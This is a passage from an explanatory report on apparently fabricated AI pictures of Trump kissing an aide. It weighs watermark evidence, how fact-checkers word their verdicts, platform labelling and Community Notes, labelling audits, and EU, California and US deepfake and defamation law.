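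Two related experiments examined viewers' trust in general. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed versions of a fake Barack Obama video to 2,005 people in Britain. More were left uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos but no better at spotting fake ones. Hany Farid told Nover and Waldvogel something similar about the September pictures: "When you sow distrust of the visual record, nothing has to be real."

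### Trump's own record

Trump has called genuine material AI at least three times on subjects that outsiders could check.

In December 2023 Trump claimed that the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives, had used AI in its advertisements to make him look bad. One, called "Feeble", showed him stumbling over words and climbing the steps of a plane with something stuck to his shoe. PolitiFact reviewed the clips and found them genuine.

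In August 2024 Trump claimed that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had used AI to invent the crowd that met her plane near Detroit. "There was nobody at the plane", he wrote, in a post quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used artificial intelligence*. A local television station had streamed the rally live. Farid compared several versions of the photo and found only a simple change in brightness or contrast, and perhaps some sharpening. He also pointed to the many other pictures and videos of the scene, according to ABC News' *Trump falsely claims a crowd photo from Harris' campaign rally in Detroit*.

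The third case was a viral video of someone throwing an object from an upper window of the White House. Trump's press team had already indicated to reporters that the video was real, but when a reporter asked him about it, he replied, "No, that's probably AI".

The Harris crowd photo is the most useful comparison for the golf-course pictures. Many people attended that event, and there was enough other footage to disprove the accusation without relying on the disputed photo. The golf-course pictures have no such supporting footage.

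Trump also posts AI-made material. PolitiFact found that his AI posts surged starting in May 2025. The most widely shared was a deepfake of two Democratic leaders, one in a sombrero, which users reshared 19,400 times.

The altered picture of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping is more awkward for the White House, because it could pass for a news photo. Trump shared it within ten days of the September kiss picture appearing. Madsen found changes by comparing it with an AFP photograph, and The Jerusalem Post reported that both first ladies also seemed to be missing. Experts also noticed mismatched lighting, skin tones and edges around the woman behind Trump, according to gen-ai.news's summary of a report by the photography site PetaPixel. The White House had not explained in any detail where the picture came from.

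Trump and his staff call some real things fake and present at least one altered thing as real, so their word can't settle whether a picture is genuine. This doesn't show that the White House is wrong about the kiss pictures. Novak predicted in September that Trump would dismiss even solid photographic proof of an affair as AI.

The same record shows why it is risky for fact-checkers to rely on the watermark alone. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photo could run it through ChatGPT with a trivial request, post the result, and let others find the watermark. Fact-checkers can guard against this by looking for an unmarked original and for other witnesses.

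### Do detectors make things worse?

In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, an opinion piece for TIME, Ziv (2026) argues that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in whatever the tools mark as genuine. People who posted ZeroGPT's verdict on the golf-course pictures, for example, were more confident than they would have been without a detector, and they were almost certainly wrong.

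The worked example shows how wrong a user can be when a watermark check finds nothing. The starting weights are still 50, 5 and 45 per cent, and we assume that only half of AI-generated or AI-edited pictures come from tools whose mark the website recognizes. That share is invented, but many generators add no mark. Finding no watermark then raises the probability that the photo is untouched from 45 per cent to 62 per cent. A user who wrongly believes that every AI tool adds a mark the website recognizes would put it above 99.9 per cent.

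This mistake affects a positive result much less. With the same half of the tools covered, the probability of an invented scene after a match is still 90.8 per cent, and that of an untouched photo is 0.2 per cent.

Ziv's argument is therefore strong against classifiers with unknown error rates and against reading "no watermark found" as "real", but weaker against looking for a watermark at all. Without that check, the missing corroboration in the first example would leave a 90.5 per cent probability that the scene was invented and an 8.6 per cent probability that the photo was untouched. With it, the probability of an untouched photo falls to almost zero. The check is also fast. Schenk had his results about twelve hours after the first known post on X, far too early for the absence of witnesses to mean much.

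The effect on honest photographers is harder to weigh. Each widely shared detector result leads people to assume that a mark means "fake", even when the photo is real, as happened with Ro Khanna's family photo.

### Choosing the words

Four descriptions of the November pictures are in use or could be, and they make different claims.

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence it needs | Does it fit? |
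|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | An AI model produced the whole scene | The maker's chat history, a signed record of how the file was made, or similar proof that there is no camera photo underneath | Plausible, but not established |
| "Made or edited with OpenAI tools" | The file went through one of OpenAI's tools | A match from a reliable watermark detector | Yes, for the copies tested |
| "Almost certainly fake" | The scene did not happen as shown | Several kinds of evidence that agree, including some from outside the file | Yes |
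| "Unproven" | Nobody has shown that the claim is true | A proper search that finds no good evidence | True, but too weak |

"AI-generated" is the most tempting label and the easiest to get wrong. A headline in The Jerusalem Post used it for the Xi picture, which shows a real meeting. The label would be wrong for the golf-course pictures if someone had pasted the woman into an old photo of Trump.

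"Made or edited with OpenAI tools" is the safest wording, but it was equally true of Khanna's football photo, and it doesn't tell readers whether the kiss happened.

Novak's wording became firmer as his evidence got stronger. He went from "probably isn't real" in September to "almost certainly fake" in December, when both the sharp and the pixelated copies had the mark.

American intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. On that scale, the first two rows of starting weights justify "almost certainly" and the third justifies "very likely". The fourth justifies only "likely", but it applies only to someone who starts out thinking that an AI-retouched photo of a real kiss is far more probable than a fake. The case for "almost certainly" is good, as long as readers don't mistake the 99 per cent for a measurement.

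Snopes rightly called the rumour of an affair "unproven". Showing that a picture is fake doesn't disprove the rumour, nor does the rumour make the picture more likely to be real. Calling the pictures themselves "unproven" would wrongly suggest that the evidence is roughly balanced.

Some headlines also assign blame. Austin's called the September picture a "Desperate Dem Fake AI Hoax", but nobody has evidence of who made it. A fair verdict on the November pictures could be short: they are almost certainly fake, the copies tested went through OpenAI's tools, the woman doesn't look like Natalie Harp, and their maker is unknown.

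## What platforms and the law do about such images

Most people who came across the golf-course pictures saw them in a social media feed, where a label would have reached them sooner than a fact-check. By 5 December, no report had turned up that Threads, Instagram or X had labelled or removed any of the posts. Novak described the posts on 1 December without mentioning a label, but a platform could have labelled some copies without anyone reporting it.

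The platforms' rules probably allow the posts to stay up, though Instagram and Threads now require a label on pictures like these. American law has no general ban on realistic fakes of two clothed people kissing. The people named in the posts could sue for defamation, though winning would be hard for a president and perhaps easier for an aide.

### Instagram and Threads

When the pictures appeared on 26 November, Meta, which owns Instagram and Threads, apparently didn't require users to label AI images. On a help page published earlier in 2026, Meta required labels on realistic video and audio but added, "This requirement does not apply to images." That conflicts with Hutchinson (2026), who writes in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram already required a label on anything made with AI.

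Under a rule change on 2 December, Instagram users must label any AI-made picture that someone could reasonably mistake for a real photo, according to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*. Cartoons and minor edits, such as colour correction or a blurred background, are exempt. An unlabelled picture stays visible to the account's followers, but Meta stops recommending it to other people. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), the person who posted the picture can add the label or ask for a review.

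The golf-course pictures need a label under this rule if AI generated them or added the woman. It is unclear whether Meta will apply the rule to posts from before 2 December. The rule restricts satire only lightly, since Meta promises not to reduce the reach of a labelled post, but a joke that depends on briefly fooling people would lose some of its effect.

Meta can also add the label itself, depending on how the picture reached the app. If someone makes a fake in ChatGPT, downloads it and uploads the same file to Threads, the file still has its Content Credentials, which Meta's systems can read. They also look for IPTC metadata, the fields where news agencies store captions and credits, because one field can record that an AI model made the picture.

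A screenshot would lose both kinds of metadata but probably keep OpenAI's watermark. KBY Technologies' account of Meta's policy mentions only the metadata standards. Meta marks its own pictures with a watermark called Content Seal rather than SynthID, according to a guide by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. The watermark in the golf-course pictures may therefore not trigger a label on Threads.

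Even when a platform detects an AI edit, the disclosure can be hard to see. Under the earlier help page, a picture whose metadata showed that AI had only modified it got no label on the post itself, so users had to open a menu to find out. Users rarely interact with the labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times, and users clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times. That is roughly one action for every 17,000 views, compared with about one in 300 on Threads.

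Instagram has also introduced a "camera capture" label for pictures taken with the app's own camera. The label would help few witnesses at a golf club, because pictures taken with a phone's ordinary camera app wouldn't get it.

### X

X relies mostly on users to apply its "Made with AI" label to their own posts, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing label (Roboin, *What does "Made with AI" on X posts mean*, 2026). X reportedly abandoned the C2PA standard after Elon Musk took over (Techyes, *X is working on 'Made with AI' labels*). In November it was testing a way to detect and tag AI posts automatically (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026), but there is no sign that the test covered the golf-course pictures.

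X's stricter rule from March doesn't apply to these images. It suspends paid creators from the platform's revenue-sharing programme if they post AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that the videos are AI-generated. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls the policy "notably narrow".

X can also add a warning to synthetic media or limit its reach, but only if it decides that the post is deceptive and causes harm. The harm requirement protects jokes, including the one Mykhailo Rohoza said he was making in September. It also makes it easy for X to leave up a picture that many viewers think is real.

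### How a Community Note gets approved

The other likely source of a warning on X is a Community Note. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't simply count the votes. It looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, using a method it has published. The core of the method predicts each rating:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

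Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the rating that user $u$ is predicted to give note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The overall average is $\mu$, and $i_u$ measures how generously the user rates. The viewpoints of the user and the note are represented by $f_u$ and $f_n$, whose product is positive if they match and negative if they clash. The note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint is $i_n$. According to X's published documentation, a note generally needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 to appear.

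The program chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. It also penalizes large values of $i_n$ more heavily than large values of $f_n$, so it attributes one-sided support to viewpoint where possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\mu+i_u$ is 0.3 for everyone and that each user's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. If a note has an $i_n$ of 0.5 and an $f_n$ of 0.1, one side would rate it 0.9 and the other 0.7, and X would show it. If a second note has an $i_n$ of 0.1 and an $f_n$ of 0.5, one side would rate it 0.9 and the other about zero. X would not show the second note even if nine-tenths of its raters came from the side that liked it, which would raise its average to about 0.8, the same as the first note's with evenly split raters.

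A note calling the kiss fake would therefore need support from some people whose ratings usually match those of Trump's critics. This requirement protects unpopular posts from a hostile majority, but it can delay or block a correct note on a partisan subject. A note that both sides support can also be wrong, as the one on Ro Khanna's football photo was.

Meta began a similar system in the United States in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme there. The system initially used X's published algorithm. A fact-check like Schenk's is no longer enough to put a warning on American Threads posts. Someone has to propose a note, and enough people with different views have to approve it.

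### When Meta removes a post

Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) describes a video that supposedly showed damaged buildings in Haifa during the June 2025 war. It appeared to be the same as one that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated, but Meta left it up. A fake picture of a kiss is much less likely to lead to physical harm, and these pictures appeared three weeks after the midterm elections.

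The closest precedent is an edited clip of Joe Biden from 2023, which repeated one moment with his granddaughter to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule but recommended labelling such misleading media instead of removing it. Meta started adding AI labels more widely in May 2024. Čejková compared versions of the policy in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* and found that in July Meta stopped listing manipulated media as misinformation to remove and listed it as content to label instead.

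Labels have caused free-speech complaints too. Meta's first label, "Made with AI", appeared on photographs with only minor edits, which surprised the people who had posted them. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes how Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording is more accurate, but it gives viewers less help in deciding whether the scene happened.

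By March 2026 the Oversight Board was also dissatisfied with the labels, calling Meta's ways of labelling AI video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. Some members wanted Meta to both label seriously deceptive posts and stop recommending them. The December rule stops recommendations of unlabelled realistic pictures, but labelled ones can still spread.

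The September kiss picture also seems to have stayed online. Nover and Waldvogel reported that Keith Edwards was still using it as a YouTube thumbnail six days after it surfaced.

### How often platforms label AI images

Platforms often fail to label AI content, even when testers don't try to hide it. In its first audit, in 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent.

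Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---:|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Instagram was the only one of the five platforms that hadn't improved since the first audit. Part of the problem came from the AI tools. Meta, for example, apparently didn't add Content Credentials to pictures from its own meta.ai site, which left platforms with less information to read. The device used for the upload also affected the result.

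More encouragingly, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content in the audit, according to IPTC, the news-industry body behind the IPTC metadata standard. This suggests that labelling can work well if the generator adds a signal and the platform looks for it. But the golf-course pictures spread on Threads, X and Instagram, and Indicator tested only Instagram, months before Meta's new rule.

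Meta's detector, which anyone can use to check a picture for the company's watermark, can miss pictures that have been cropped. In July, Reuters made 40 pictures with Muse Image, Meta's new image generator, and ran them through the detector. It recognized all the originals. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, it missed 22 of the 40, or 55 per cent, according to the report carried by GDN Online. With so few pictures, the true miss rate for crops like these could plausibly be from 40 to 70 per cent.

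Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026) quotes Siwei Lyu, whom Reuters interviewed, making a similar point about watermarks in general, though he hadn't tested the tool. He added that the damage depends on the watermark's design. The Reuters result therefore doesn't show that SynthID would fail in the same way.

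### Whether labels and notes change minds

Labelling content as AI-generated makes people more sceptical of it, even when it is true. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed participants headlines with and without the label "AI-generated". The label made people less likely to believe a headline and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article.

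The finding is about headlines, so the size of the effect may differ for photographs. The same assumption would still be harmful, because an "AI info" label is correct on both Khanna's family photo and a fabricated image of a kiss.

Labelling some posts can also make the rest look more reliable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) tested this in two experiments with 5,271 and 1,568 people. Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines found the false headlines without warnings more believable than participants who saw no warnings did. If the effect is similar for pictures, a platform that labels 14 per cent of its AI images could be making the other 86 per cent more believable than if it labelled none.

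X's Community Notes reduce sharing, but they usually arrive late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts with proposed notes, comparing those whose notes became public with a weighted mix of similar posts whose notes didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 per cent and likes by about 44 per cent. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

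In a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted notes that gave context more than warnings that only called a post misleading. A useful note on the golf-course pictures would link to the watermark result and state that no reliable source has reported the scene.

### Whether ChatGPT should have made the picture

OpenAI allows pictures of real politicians. When it released a new image generator in March 2025, it stopped blocking requests for adult public figures and let them opt out instead. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, argued that staff at AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create. The change allowed political satire, which a blanket ban would block along with the fakes.

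OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, which the company may have reworded since, prohibit using a person's photorealistic likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Someone who asked for a realistic photo of Trump kissing Harp and published it as news would break that rule. An obvious cartoon of the same scene probably wouldn't break it.

This rule is hard to enforce when someone requests a picture, because the harm depends on what they do with it. A request for "Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course" could lead to a labelled joke or a hoax. No published test shows whether ChatGPT would have refused that request in November, and the watermark doesn't prove that anyone made such a request.

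### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide AI generators and for people who use them. The companies must mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-made, except where the tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original. OpenAI's watermark and Content Credentials are such marks.

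The EU's AI Act requires a user who publishes a deepfake to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI-generated picture of the president kissing his aide fits that definition. The duty doesn't cover purely personal, non-professional use, so it might apply to a news site run for profit but not to someone sharing the picture with friends.

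The rule is looser for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the AI content, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Rohoza's kind of joke might not count as evidently satirical, because nothing in the September picture itself shows that it is a joke.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to start marking their output as AI-generated, and a provisional deal in May 2026 moved that deadline up to 2 December 2026. The date still needs checking against the final text. The extension doesn't affect the duty to disclose deepfakes. Fines can be as high as €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act can also apply to people outside the EU if the output is used there,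 but a regulator would first have to find out who owns a site like USAtoss.

California's law may have more effect on American feeds. From 1 January 2027, the law as enacted requires large platforms to check content for provenance data that follows a recognized standard and to show users what they find. Platforms also may not knowingly strip that data if keeping it is technically feasible. This would help most with new files that still have Content Credentials. It is less clear whether SynthID counts as a recognized standard.

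### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, the main federal law on deepfakes, covers only images showing nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so it doesn't apply to a clothed kiss. The act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI forgeries. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

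A fake of the same two people naked would come under the Act, even if its maker meant it as satire. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the removal rule is open to abuse. Platforms have an incentive to grant doubtful requests, because the Act protects them if they remove a lawful picture in good faith, but they risk action by the Federal Trade Commission if they wrongly leave one up. Trump added to the concern in a speech to Congress in March 2025, when he said he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

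Nobody is known to have asked a platform to remove the golf-course pictures under the Act, and a platform would have good grounds to refuse such a request.

### State laws on political deepfakes

More than twenty states restrict deceptive AI content about elections, but these laws mostly protect candidates in the weeks before a vote. Texas's 2019 law, for example, covers deepfake videos published within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result. The November pictures are not videos, and they appeared 23 days after the midterms. The September picture came out 50 days before the vote, but Trump wasn't on the ballot.

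A federal judge has struck down two of the broader laws, which California passed in 2024 after Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. One law restricted deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued, and in August 2025 Judge John Mendez found that the first law violated the First Amendment, which protects parody and much false speech. He found that the second conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

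### Defamation and false light

Trump could sue over a false picture that implies adultery. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling on public officials, he would need clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A person who honestly believed ZeroGPT's "93% real" result would have a good defence, but someone who generated the scene and passed it off as news would not, because they would have known it was invented.

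Satire has further protection. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected a preacher's claim for emotional distress over a crude parody because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. A realistic photograph with a caption presenting it as real is much harder to defend on that ground than a cartoon.

Harp's position is less certain because the *Sullivan* standard applies to government employees who have, or appear to have, substantial responsibility for public business. She prints documents for the president but also publishes his posts, so a court could decide either way. She became widely known mainly because other people talked about her, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1979, in the case of a scientist mocked by a senator, that people can't turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. If a court treated her as a private person, she would generally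 have to prove only carelessness, though she would still have to meet the *Sullivan* standard for some kinds of damages.

Harp might still have a defamation claim even if the picture shows a stranger, because the posts name her and a false caption can defame someone.

A related claim, false light, covers publicity that gives a highly offensive and false impression of someone. It would be of little use in Florida, where the kiss supposedly took place, because the state's supreme court refused to recognize it in 2008. The judges thought it largely duplicated defamation and could discourage legitimate speech.

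Either of them would also need someone to sue. Section 230 protects the platforms and generally protects users who share another person's post, but it doesn't cover captions those users write. To identify an anonymous poster, a plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order X or the website's registrar to hand over account details. Many American courts first require some evidence that the claim is sound, so that powerful people can't unmask critics just by filing a lawsuit.
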